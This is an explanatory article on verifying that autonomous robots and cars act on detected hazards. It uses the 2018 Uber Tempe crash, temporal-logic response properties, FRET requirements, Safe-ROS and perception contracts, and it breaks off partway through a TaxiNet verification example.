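# Verifying that a detected hazard leads to an executed action in autonomous planning systems

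## Autonomous planning systems and the logic used to check them

An autonomous planning system is a machine, such as a driverless car or a delivery robot, whose software works out for itself what the machine should do next. Formal verification uses mathematics and logic to check that such software meets a stated requirement. Wherever these machines share space with people, one requirement is that they detect dangerous conditions, called hazards, and act on them in time to prevent harm. A machine can detect a hazard and still fail to act on it, as happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

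### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the SUV was traveling at 44 mph when the software first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, and was still traveling at 39 mph when it hit her. The software tracked her from the first detection onward and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

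Much of what went wrong in between resulted from how the software classified objects. It assigned each detected object a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded those positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
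| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

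The software treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her, but at 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency.

The software then held back braking for one second, as it was designed to do in an emergency, while it rechecked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression" and used it to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a rate of change in deceleration (jerk) above 5 m/s³. No alert sounded when the second began, and the SUV covered about 19 metres before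 it ended. After that, the software could brake at maximum only if this would avoid the collision altogether. Maximum braking would not have avoided this collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a communication delay makes it unclear whether the slowdown had begun before she took the wheel.

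When the one-second suppression began, the software was already too late to reach full braking within its own limits. Only 1.2 seconds were left before impact, and with jerk capped at 5 m/s³, deceleration needs 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². The software had by then spent more than four seconds with a detection but no correct prediction. Uber later removed action suppression and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. When the company ran the sensor data from the crash through the newer software, controlled braking began more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That version contained other changes too, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of either fix.

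The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber's setup also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the experimental software was driving, partly because the brake module had no rule for choosing between braking commands if both systems sent one. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

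### From sensor to actuator

Engineers usually describe an autonomous planning system as a chain of components. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce raw data, and perception software turns the data into a list of objects. *MoDitector* (2025), a paper on testing driving systems, divides the next stages into prediction, which estimates where the objects will go; planning, which picks a path; and control, which converts the path into steering and acceleration commands. Many robots also have a plan executive, which issues the steps of a plan one at a time and tracks whether each has finished. The chain ends with the actuators, the motors and brakes that do the physical work. Some driving systems instead use a neural network that maps camera images directly to steering, throttle and braking. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap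 in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) contrasts these end-to-end designs with modular ones.

Here, a hazard is a danger in the world, such as the woman in the road in Tempe. The hazard signal is the message or percept that reports the hazard to the system, and it may be missing, late or wrong. A belief is an entry in the decision-making program's internal record of the world. A command is a message from that program that orders an action, and the effect is the physical result, such as the car standing still. In Tempe, the hazard signal arrived early but with the wrong content, and by the time a command followed, the car had almost no road left in which to slow down or stop.

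Many robots pass these messages through the Robot Operating System (ROS), which, despite its name, is middleware, software that carries data between other programs. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) describes a ROS system as a network of nodes, which are programs written in C++ or Python. A node publishes messages on a named channel, called a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic can receive them. The publisher needs no information about its subscribers, so an engineer can replace the camera software without changing the planner. It also means that a node can publish a stop command that no other node receives, for example because the subscriber has crashed or someone has misspelt the topic's name. Messages can also be lost if they arrive faster than a subscriber handles them, because it stores waiting messages in a buffer of fixed size. Luckcuck cites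 work that modelled the publishing rates and buffer sizes of a set of nodes and used a verification tool to check that no buffer overflows.

### Agents with beliefs, goals and plans

Almost any kind of component can make the decisions, including a neural network. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) argues for having a rational agent make the important choices. A rational agent is a program that has explicit reasons for what it chooses. The predominant design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are its information about the world, which may be incomplete or false; its desires are long-term goals; its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. These are all entries in data structures and don't imply that the program has a mind. The programmer supplies plans that list what to do for a given goal and a given set of beliefs. The agent then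 repeats a cycle in which it adds beliefs from perception, processes messages, selects an intention and a plan, and executes the next steps.

In the sample plan, if the goal is to eat and the agent's beliefs include having money and having no food, the agent goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and finally adds the belief that it has eaten. The program adds this belief because it has reached the end of the plan, not because a sensor has confirmed it. Unless the eating action itself reports a failure, the program adds the belief even if the agent hasn't eaten.

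The same thing looks worse in a machine that moves. Take an invented delivery robot that carries medicines along hospital corridors and must stop when a person steps into its path. A detector node watches the corridor and publishes a message when someone is in the way. The agent turns the message into a belief, `person_ahead`, and has this plan for it:

```
+person_ahead : Belief(moving)
    <- Action(send_stop),
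       +Belief(stopped).
```

When the belief `person_ahead` appears and the agent also has the belief `moving`, the agent sends the stop command and then adds the belief `stopped`. The plan executive forwards the command to the wheel controller, which applies the brakes. If every link works, the robot stops and the new belief is correct, but if the command is lost before it reaches the wheel controller, the agent still adds `stopped` while the robot keeps rolling towards the person.

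### Traces, "always" and "eventually"

Proving anything about the robot requires an exact description of its behaviour. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard form of description. A model consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and labels that record which simple statements are true in each state. A behaviour, or trace, is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that begins in a permitted starting state and follows the model's transitions, possibly for ever. One trace of the delivery robot might have the labels {moving}, then {moving, person}, then {moving, person, braking}, then {person, still}.

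Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, makes statements about whole traces. Two of its operators do most of the work:

- □p, "always p", holds at a point in a trace if p is true there and at every later point.
- ◇p, "eventually p", holds if p is true there or at some later point.

Each can replace the other with the help of "not" (¬), since □p means the same as ¬◇¬p. They also nest: on an infinite trace, □◇p requires p to be true again and again without end. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building with two offices O₁ and O₂, a conference room C and a break room B:

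□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C) ∧ ◇B

The robot must keep returning to both offices forever, never be in the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once.

The conference-room clause is a safety property: something bad never happens. A finite stretch of trace is enough to break it, because once the robot has rolled into a busy meeting nothing it does later can undo that. The break-room clause is a liveness property: something good eventually happens. No finite stretch can break it, since a robot that has not yet visited the break room may still get there. (Manganaris and colleagues use a finer classification, in which ◇B is a "guarantee" and □◇O₁ a "recurrence" property.)

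The requirement that a car "eventually brakes" is too weak for hazards because it sets no deadline. The Tempe crash satisfies it, since the operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact. Adding a deadline fixes this and makes the requirement a safety property, because a finite trace is enough to detect a missed deadline.

### Three families of verification

A model checker explores every possible execution of a model and checks whether each one satisfies a given property. If one doesn't, the tool returns a counterexample, a step-by-step trace to the violation that engineers can use to find the fault. Exhaustive search becomes difficult for large systems, because thirty independent yes-or-no variables already give more than a billion combinations and realistic systems have far more variables. This problem is known as state-space explosion. Program model checkers run on the program itself, which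 removes the risk that a separate model of the code differs from the code. AJPF, the tool that Fisher and colleagues use, does this for BDI agents, but engineers still have to model the program's environment.

Deductive proof, or theorem proving, uses logical argument instead of a search through the system's states. The engineer writes the system and the property as logical statements and derives the property from the system's description, while software checks the steps and finds many of them itself. To prove an "always" property, the engineer usually looks for an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step, and implies the property. This avoids enumerating the states, so the method also covers systems with infinitely many, such as a vehicle whose position and speed vary continuously. Luckcuck mentions a collision-avoidance proof for a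 ground rover in which the tool carried out 85% of the steps automatically. He also warns that theorem proving may take longer to learn than the alternatives, and that its results are harder to explain to people without a mathematical background.

Runtime verification checks the system while it operates. A monitor, a separate and usually simpler program, reads events from the running system or its logs and compares them with the formal property. On a mismatch, it can record the failure, alert a person or trigger a safe stop. Because the events come from the real environment, a monitor can catch errors in the design-time model of the world. However, it cannot cover runs that have not happened. *Formal Modeling and Verification of Publisher-Subscriber Paradigm in ROS 2* (2024) notes this limit when comparing monitors with exhaustive checking. A monitor also can never report a violation of a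 property that requires an event to happen "eventually" but sets no deadline, because the event could still happen later.

### Which parts researchers usually verify

Most of the published work uses model checking. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) narrowed more than 20,000 search results down to 181 papers from 2007 to 2024. Of the 181, 130 used model checking, 24 used runtime verification and 18 used theorem proving. The search terms named those three approaches and no others, so the counts are poor evidence of how common other methods are, as the paper acknowledges. Only 31 of the papers applied a formal method to a learned component such as a neural network.

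Exhaustive checking suits an agent choosing among plans, because the agent moves through a limited number of distinct situations, but it does not suit camera images or tyre friction. Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend formal verification for the agent's choices, mathematical analysis and simulation for continuous control, and physical testing for the hardware. They acknowledge that this gives guarantees about the system's decisions, "not about its overall effects". Luckcuck notes that such checks also assume that the sensors are correct.

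Papers do not always spell that assumption out. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, meaning machines in which software controls a physical process. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and they describe the link between the two with a formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, x is the data used in the design, w is the machine, e is its environment, and u is all four together; ⊨ means "satisfies". A guarantee Ĝ proved about the model becomes a fact G about the machine if the assumptions A hold. Modelling assumptions made up 53.8% of the labels assigned in the survey, and sensing and perception assumptions made up 8.5%. Perception assumptions were scarce even for safety guarantees, where a missed obstacle matters most. Only 2% of the guarantees concerned timing, but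 the survey left out research on real-time scheduling, which probably lowers that figure.

Verification of end-to-end driving systems is further behind because they have no separate decision-maker to check. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey from August, finds that formal verification of these systems is much less developed than benchmark testing. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) describes verifying them against the disturbances a vehicle actually meets as "largely unexplored". Monitoring them is also difficult because a monitor needs a formal property to compare events with. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that writing such a property over what a neural network extracts from images is still an open challenge.

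*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop with 30 participants, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. In one of its case studies, the requirements for a robotic arm for catching space debris appeared satisfied in simulation but ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, argue that the connections between a system's parts are what make it difficult to verify. Their example is the rule that a vehicle must stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian it detects. The rule covers how the vehicle perceives the pedestrian, what it decides and how it executes the decision, which are described in terms of sensor readings, logical choices and physical motion respectively. Verifying any one of these stages may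 be feasible, they write, but linking one to the next is hard, and a claim about the whole vehicle depends on those links. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) makes it a design requirement that the interfaces between perception, planning and control expose enough information for someone to check the connections.

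## Stating the requirement from hazard to action

The rule that a vehicle must stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it detects has a common shape: whenever one thing happens, another must follow. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, call this the response pattern. They collected 555 formal specifications from at least 35 sources, in fields from avionics to operating systems, and sorted them into a small catalogue of patterns. Response was the most frequent, with 245 of the 555. In linear temporal logic, which according to *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) is also the predominant logic for robot requirements, the pattern is

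□(trigger → ◇response)

At every point in the trace, if the trigger is true, the response must be true then or later. A typical requirement of this form is that an operating system grants a resource after a program requests it. Even short formulas are easy to get wrong. In about ten of the collected specifications, the formula clearly contradicted its prose description or made no sense.

### From an English sentence to a formula

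Many engineers therefore start from English. FRET, NASA's open-source Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, accepts sentences in a restricted English called FRETish and generates the formula. It also draws a diagram of what the sentence means and lets users simulate the formula to check that it captures what they intended (Mavridou, Rhein et al.).

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, used FRET for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. A BDI agent acts as its safety system, and the English requirement was that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The FRETish version was "whenever too_close agilex_agent shall eventually satisfy stopped". FRET reads it field by field:

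| Field | Entry | Part of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| scope | left out, so the requirement always applies | the outer □ |
| condition | whenever too_close | the trigger |
| component | agilex_agent | none |
| probability | left out | none |
| timing | eventually | ◇ |
| response | stopped | the response |

The result is □(too_close → ◇stopped).

The requirement changed in several ways when it was formalised. "Immediately" became "eventually", because the model checker AJPF cannot express explicit times, a limitation that Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge. The 5 cm threshold moved from the requirement to a line of Java that compares the shortest laser reading with 0.05. The formula omits the component's name, so it would also be true if some other part of the robot did the stopping. To check the agent, Benjumea and colleagues also replaced both halves of the formula with the agent's beliefs.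 Writing B p for "the agent believes p", they verified □(B too_close → ◇B stopped).

The word "when" causes trouble of its own. NASA (2022) gives the example of an autopilot that must change state when the pilot is in control, and asks whether this applies every time the condition holds or only when it becomes true. FRETish has different words for the two readings. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, wrote requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed, among them "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". Abbreviating the two conditions to `lost` and `still`, and writing ○ for "at the next point", FRET produces

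□((¬lost ∧ ○lost) → ○still) ∧ (lost → still)

The first half of the formula covers the step at which `lost` turns from false to true, and the second covers a run that begins with `lost` already true. The robot meets the requirement even if it stops for one step and then moves again while it still cannot track the user. With "whenever" in place of "upon", the formula would be □(lost → still), and the robot would have to stay still for as long as tracking was lost. "Immediately" means at the same point in the trace, which doesn't imply that a physical arm can stop without delay.

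The dressing robot's 146 requirements in ordinary English became 117 distinct FRETish requirements. Numbers based on an expert's experience of laboratory dressing experiments replaced vague words. "Timely" became 5 clock ticks in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that a valid formula can still express the wrong requirement. For example, one requirement was to listen for the user's voice while giving spoken feedback, and another was to stop the feedback when the user spoke. Both became the same FRETish sentence, which applied only once the robot had detected speech. A robot with a broken microphone would therefore satisfy the sentence even though it could not hear the user.

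### Four properties for one hazard

The same loss can happen with any hazard, so it helps to name each step between the danger and the action. For the delivery robot in the hospital corridor:

- **h** (hazard): a person is in the robot's path.
- **s** (signal): the detector's message reaches the agent.
- **b** (belief): the agent adds the belief `person_ahead`.
- **c** (command): the agent sends the stop command.
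- **e** (effect): the robot is standing still.

The hazard and the effect are conditions in the corridor that can last for some time, while s, b and c are momentary events in the software. Let k stand for contact between the moving robot and the person. Each property below is true of the run beside it, but the robot hits the person in every run.

| Property | Run | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| □(s → ◇b) | {h}, {h, s}, {h, b}, {h, k}, … | The agent adds the belief, but no plan sends a command. |
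| □(b → ◇c) | {h}, {h, s}, {h, b}, {h, c}, {h, k}, … | The agent sends the command, which is lost on the way to the wheels. |
| □(c → ◇e) | {h}, {h}, {h, k}, … | The brakes work, but the detector misses the person, so no command comes. |
| □(h → ◇e) | {h}, {h}, {h, k}, {e}, … | The robot comes to rest after the collision. |

The third run satisfies the first three properties because s, b and c never occur in it. A property that holds only because its trigger never occurs is called vacuous. Combining the three properties gives a result that starts from the message, so a proof that starts from the person also needs □(h → ◇s).

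The dressing robot has a requirement of that kind. Whenever a collision with the user is possible, the robot must detect it with a probability of at least 0.9, the expert's figure for "a high level of accuracy". Under a separate requirement, the robot must pause whenever it detects a potential collision. The first requirement allows a miss probability of up to 0.1, and a missed collision does not trigger a pause, so the robot can always meet the second requirement and still run into the user.

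Only □(h → ◇e) is an end-to-end property, with both its trigger and its response in the physical world. Its weakness is time. One remedy is a deadline, which turns it into a bounded response. Another is to forbid contact before the stop:

□(h → (¬k U (e ∧ ¬k)))

Here p U q, read "p until q", means that q eventually becomes true and p is true at every point before then. Dwyer and colleagues found 41 specifications of this constrained kind, in which some event must not occur between the trigger and the response. The formula expresses the hospital's requirement without specifying times, but proving it requires knowing the robot's speed and braking distance.

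### A belief that the robot has stopped

In *Safe-ROS*, both the trigger and the response were beliefs. The equivalent for the delivery robot is the belief property □(b → ◇B stopped), and it sounds close to the command property □(b → ◇c). Neither implies the other. Two faulty versions of the robot's plan are enough to show it, assuming that the agent has the belief `moving` whenever a person appears. The first version has lost the line that sends the command:

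```
+person_ahead : Belief(moving)
    <- +Belief(stopped).
```

The belief property holds and the command property fails. The robot drives on, with `stopped` in its records. The second version has lost the other line:

```
+person_ahead : Belief(moving)
    <- Action(send_stop).
```

Now the command property holds and the belief property fails, but the robot still stops if its brakes work. The result of a belief check therefore can't prove that the robot is safe or unsafe.

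The agent in *Safe-ROS* has a single plan, which performs `stop_moving` and then adds the belief `stopped`. The verified property would still hold if a programmer deleted `stop_moving`. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes AJPF's two operators. One is true when the agent believes a given statement, and the other is true when a given action was the last one the agent performed. A property that used the second operator would fail if `stop_moving` were deleted, but it would not detect that the wheels never received a command the agent sent. A belief can carry information about the wheels if it comes from a speed sensor instead of the plan, but the property then depends on that sensor.

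### When the requirement applies

Dwyer and colleagues pair each pattern with a scope, the part of a run in which it must hold. A requirement can apply globally, before some event R, after some event Q, between Q and R, or after Q until R. In their collection, 80% of specifications were global. In FRET, the scope is usually an operating mode. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) compares four projects. Of the 121 requirements for a lung ventilator, 70 applied only in a particular mode, while the requirements for an inspection rover and a grasping robot had no scope.

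Suppose the hospital wants the stopping rule to apply during deliveries, from departure (Q) to arrival (R). "Between Q and R" looks right. The formula for it in *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the catalogue's online list, begins

□((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ ◇R) → …

and the ◇R restricts the rule to trips that end in an arrival. A robot that drives into people and never reaches the ward satisfies it. "After Q until R" drops that condition and covers unfinished trips too. Both versions leave out the moment of arrival itself, because the catalogue's scopes exclude the closing state, so a person standing at the ward door just as the robot arrives may fall outside the rule. Cabrera Castillos, Dadeau and colleagues criticise the catalogue more generally because its formulas do not always match the natural reading of the pattern and scope.

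A requirement with a narrow scope can remove protection at the moment it is needed. Volvo's emergency braking in Tempe in effect had a narrow scope, because it worked only while Uber's software was not driving. Global scope is the sensible default for a rule about people in the robot's path, and any exception should be justified.

### How long the stop must last

Nothing in ◇e requires the robot to remain still. It may halt for an instant and then roll forward into the person. The obvious repair, □(h → ◇□e), goes too far, because the first person to cross the corridor would immobilise the robot forever. A more useful version is

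□(h → ◇(e ∧ (e W ¬h)))

where p W q, "p weak until q", is like "until" except that q need not ever happen, in which case p must stay true forever. The robot has to come to rest and stay there until its path is clear. The first e is necessary. Without it, the formula would become true as soon as the person left the path, whether or not the robot had stopped.

The software still needs some way to know that the path is clear, and *Safe-ROS* gives two different rules for this. Its agent sends stop signals to a node between the planner and the wheels. According to the system description, the node lets the robot move again once no new stop signals arrive. In the node's formal model, a stop lasts until a message with the value `false` arrives. Under the first rule, losing a stop signal has the same result as a clear path, whereas losing the `false` message under the second leaves the robot stopped,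 which is inconvenient but safer. Both rules are compatible with the property □(too_close → ◇stopped).

Stopping may also be the wrong effect to require. Benjumea and colleagues note that it does not guarantee safety if the robot stops close to a hazard.

### One stop for several people, and stops that are no longer needed

One response can answer any number of triggers. *Response Property Pattern*, the catalogue's entry, notes that a cause need not have its own effect. This is usually harmless when the response is a stop, because one halt can protect two people who step out one after the other. It matters more for a robot that must alert a nurse about each fallen patient, because a single alert after two falls satisfies the formula. With "upon", a second person who steps out while the first is still there creates no new obligation, because h was already true.

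The designer also has to decide what cancels an obligation. If the person steps aside before the robot has come to rest, it seems pointless to insist on a stop, which suggests □(h → ◇(e ∨ ¬h)). But a person whom the robot has knocked aside is no longer in its path either, so a collision would cancel the duty to stop. Adding the contact condition closes the gap:

□(h → (¬k U (¬k ∧ (e ∨ ¬h))))

Either the robot stops or the path clears, and no contact occurs before or at that moment.

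Cancellation also appears in the requirements for a rover that Luckcuck and colleagues simulated in a nuclear waste store. The rover must inspect every waypoint unless it meets high radiation, when it must abandon the mission and return to the entrance. The formula for each inspection includes the absence of danger in its trigger, "the rover has arrived and has no belief that radiation is dangerous". If a radiation warning arrives after the trigger but before the inspection, the formula still requires the inspection. To let a late warning cancel the duty, the designer would have to include danger in the required outcome, as in ◇(inspection ∨ danger).

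### Matching the response to its trigger

The rover also shows what happens when a response does not identify what it responds to. Its written contract says that when the rover is at waypoint i and has not inspected it, the agent must issue the command inspect(i). The agent's program, however, has an action called just `inspect`, with no waypoint number. Luckcuck and colleagues translated the contract into twelve properties, one for each waypoint. Leaving out the conditions about radiation and the return to the entrance, each one had the form

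□(arrived at waypoint i → ◇(last action was inspect))

With i = 4, the rover can arrive at waypoint 4, leave without inspecting it, and perform `inspect` at waypoint 5. The property for waypoint 4 then becomes true. All the other formulas can hold in the same way as long as the rover inspects something later.

Luckcuck and colleagues noticed this and verified a second version, in which the response is the agent's belief that it has carried out the inspection. The program adds a belief with the waypoint's number, such as `inspected(4)`, directly after the `inspect` action, so the response includes the number again. They consider this version closer to the contract's intent, which is true for finding a skipped waypoint. But if the inspection command were lost between the agent and the radiation sensor, the agent could still record waypoint 4 as inspected. Putting the number in the action itself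 would match the response to its trigger without relying on a belief. The sensor's contract already includes the number in both, since it requires the sensor to confirm `inspected(i)` after receiving `inspect(i)`.

Linear temporal logic cannot express "for every waypoint", so twelve waypoints need twelve formulas. FRET has the same limitation. Farrell and colleagues worked around it in two projects. In one, they used extra variables in seven requirements, which they later replaced by hand in the language of the verification tool. In the other, they used a naming convention to refer to all of an engine's sensors. These workarounds suit a fixed list of waypoints better than a hospital corridor, where nobody knows in advance how many people there will be.

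### Ruling out the robot that never moves

If h means that a person appears and e means that the robot is standing still, a robot with no motors satisfies □(h → ◇e) because it is always standing still. The response pattern requires the effect to occur at or after each hazard, but also allows it at any other time. A useful specification therefore needs companion requirements.

One candidate is the converse pattern, precedence. *Precedence Property Pattern* describes it as a requirement that one event can occur only if another has enabled it, such as granting a resource only after a request. For the delivery robot it would be

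¬e W h

A requirement that the robot must not stand still until a hazard has occurred excludes the motorless robot, but it also rejects every real robot, because they all start out parked. It also places no constraint on the robot after the first hazard. It is more sensible to apply the requirement to the stop command, because a parked robot doesn't need one. Even then, the formula must apply separately to each command to rule out needless stops after the first hazard.

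What really excludes the motorless robot is a requirement to make progress. If o means that a nurse has ordered a medicine and d means that the robot has delivered it, then

□(o → ◇d)

is another response property, and no parked robot can satisfy it once an order comes in. The inspection rover has a similar requirement: eventually it has inspected all the waypoints, or the mission has ended because of high radiation. The second half needs care. If the check relies on the agent's beliefs, a sensor stuck on "red" would send the rover back to the entrance on every mission, and the rover would pass.

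*Safe-ROS* contains a companion requirement for a single component, the node between the planner and the wheels. Benjumea and colleagues wrote a model of the node in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against written conditions, and proved two of them:

- If there is a stop request, the node outputs zero velocity.
- If there is no stop request, the node passes on the planner's velocity unchanged.

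A node that always outputs zero would satisfy the first condition but not the second. Neither condition prevents the planner from sending zero-velocity commands indefinitely, so the robot as a whole still needs a progress requirement.

Companion requirements can also contradict the original one. If someone stands in the corridor forever, no robot can both wait for a clear path and deliver the medicine by that route. FRET can look for such conflicts with a realisability check, which tests whether any system could meet all the requirements together. For the dressing robot, the check found a conflict between one requirement to confirm a command immediately when there was ambiguity or risk and two others that called for more than one form of input before any confirmation. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a new wording but did not report whether it removed the conflict. On the safety requirements,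 the check timed out for two groups and crashed on a third. In four more groups, it found that the requirements could not all hold at the first moment of a run because they left out assumptions about how the robot starts.

For the delivery robot, the natural way out is an assumption about the corridor:

□◇¬h → □(o → ◇d)

If the path becomes clear again and again, the robot must deliver every order. Taken literally, this requirement is still too demanding, because a path that clears for only a tenth of a second at a time meets the assumption but doesn't let the robot through. The designer has to specify how long the path stays clear each time.

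Requirements against needless stops carry a risk of their own, as Uber's action suppression showed in Tempe.

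## From the physical hazard to the signal the planner receives

For the delivery robot, □(h → ◇s) means that whenever a person is in the robot's path (h), the detector's message (s) eventually follows. Ordinary software delivers the message, and a model checker can check that step. The earlier step is difficult because the detector has to turn a grid of pixel values into the statement that someone is there.

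To prove that a detector is correct, an engineer first has to define "correct". This is easy for a condition on positions, such as "the robot is within a metre of the wall". But nobody has a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly those images that show a person, and such a formula could replace the neural network. Verification therefore usually starts after perception. According to *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020), proofs about ground robots typically assume that the system already knows where the relevant obstacles are, to within some error. In the paper's example of a car approaching a stop sign, the sign's position m is given in the proof, whereas a real car has to work it out from camera images. A check that begins at s in this way does not verify perception.

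Engineers can prove some properties of image networks directly, such as that tiny pixel changes do not change the output. This doesn't help much with □(h → ◇s), because a detector that never reports anyone also has that property. Researchers instead replace the missing definition with a claim about how wrong perception can be, and prove the rest of the system safe given that claim.

### Perception contracts

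One such claim is a perception contract, which lists the permitted reports for each true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines it with two conditions. Here x is the true state (positions and speeds), w is the surroundings, such as lighting and weather, and r(x, w) is the perception software's report. M(x) is the set of reports permitted in state x, and R is a set of safe states that the system must never leave.

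- **Conformance:** for every x in R and every w in the tested range, r(x, w) is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** for every x in R and every report in M(x), the controller's response keeps the system in R.

If correctness and conformance both hold and the system starts in R, it stays there at every step. Engineers can prove correctness because it concerns the control software and the physics, but they can only test conformance against data because it concerns the network and the outside world.

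Suppose the contract for the delivery robot is that the reported distance to a person is within 0.3 m of the true distance. If the robot needs 1 m to stop, braking when the reported distance falls to 1.3 m is enough, ignoring the time between reports. This margin does not cover missed detections, because a detector that misses someone reports "path clear" instead of a distance. If the contract permits that report with a person 1 m away, the system is incorrect unless the robot also stops when the path is reported clear. The contract can allow misses at ten metres, but it has to rule them out completely at close range, and no amount of test data can establish that they never happen there.

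Miao and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car that follows another car along a lane, using the object detector YOLO and a lane-detection network. They combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with the networks it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. In the other 45, it left its lane or hit the car in front.

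They then used the contract in reverse, training another network on 5,000 pairs of true states and reports to estimate which true states could have produced the current report. The controller acts on the most dangerous of these. This made 33 of the 45 scenarios safe and lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average. Their theorem guarantees safety in all 45 only if the estimated set always contains the true state. The set contained it 91.2% of the time on test data, and did not always contain it in the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, according to the logs.

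Another option is to model the camera. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a small network to generate the image a camera would see from a given position, with adjustable physical conditions such as lighting. A verifier can then check the controller against every image the network can generate within a range of conditions. On an emergency-braking benchmark with colour images, which nobody had verified before, the method either proved safety or found a failure for over 80% of the starting states. The result applies to the real camera only to the extent that the generated images match what it would see.

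### Putting a probability on the response

Since no detector finds everyone, a requirement that allows for some misses is more realistic. A probabilistic response property puts a lower limit on the chance that the response follows. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, use the example of a car that must make an emergency stop within five seconds whenever it observes a pedestrian in the road. With a probability attached, their formula becomes

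P≥0.99 [ □(pedestrian → ◇≤5 speed = 0) ]

A probabilistic model checker, such as the widely used tool PRISM, calculates this probability from a model whose steps have known chances.

In the English version of the formula, the trigger is the car *observing* a pedestrian, which is the signal rather than the hazard. Peper and colleagues' models record both the true state and the system's estimate of it, so an engineer can define "pedestrian" by either. If the definition uses the estimate, a car that never observes anyone satisfies the property vacuously.

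The position of the probability also matters. In the formula above, 0.99 is the chance that the car responds to every pedestrian in the whole run. The weaker version □(pedestrian → P≥0.99[◇≤5 speed = 0]) requires only that the car have at least a 99% chance of stopping in time for each pedestrian. If the car meets 100 pedestrians and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it stops in time for all of them can be as low as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

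### TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions

The probabilities for perception have to come from data. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, did this for TaxiNet, a neural network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From a camera image, TaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and how far its heading is off. Their method has four steps:

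1. Divide the true positions into five bands of distance and three of heading, which gives 15 states. An error state covers anything more than 8 m or 35° off.
2. For each state, run TaxiNet on images taken there and count how often it gives each estimate. These frequencies become the model's probabilities.
3. Add the controller and the aircraft's motion. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chances for the next state depend only on the current one.
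4. Use PRISM to calculate the probability of reaching the error state within a set number of steps.

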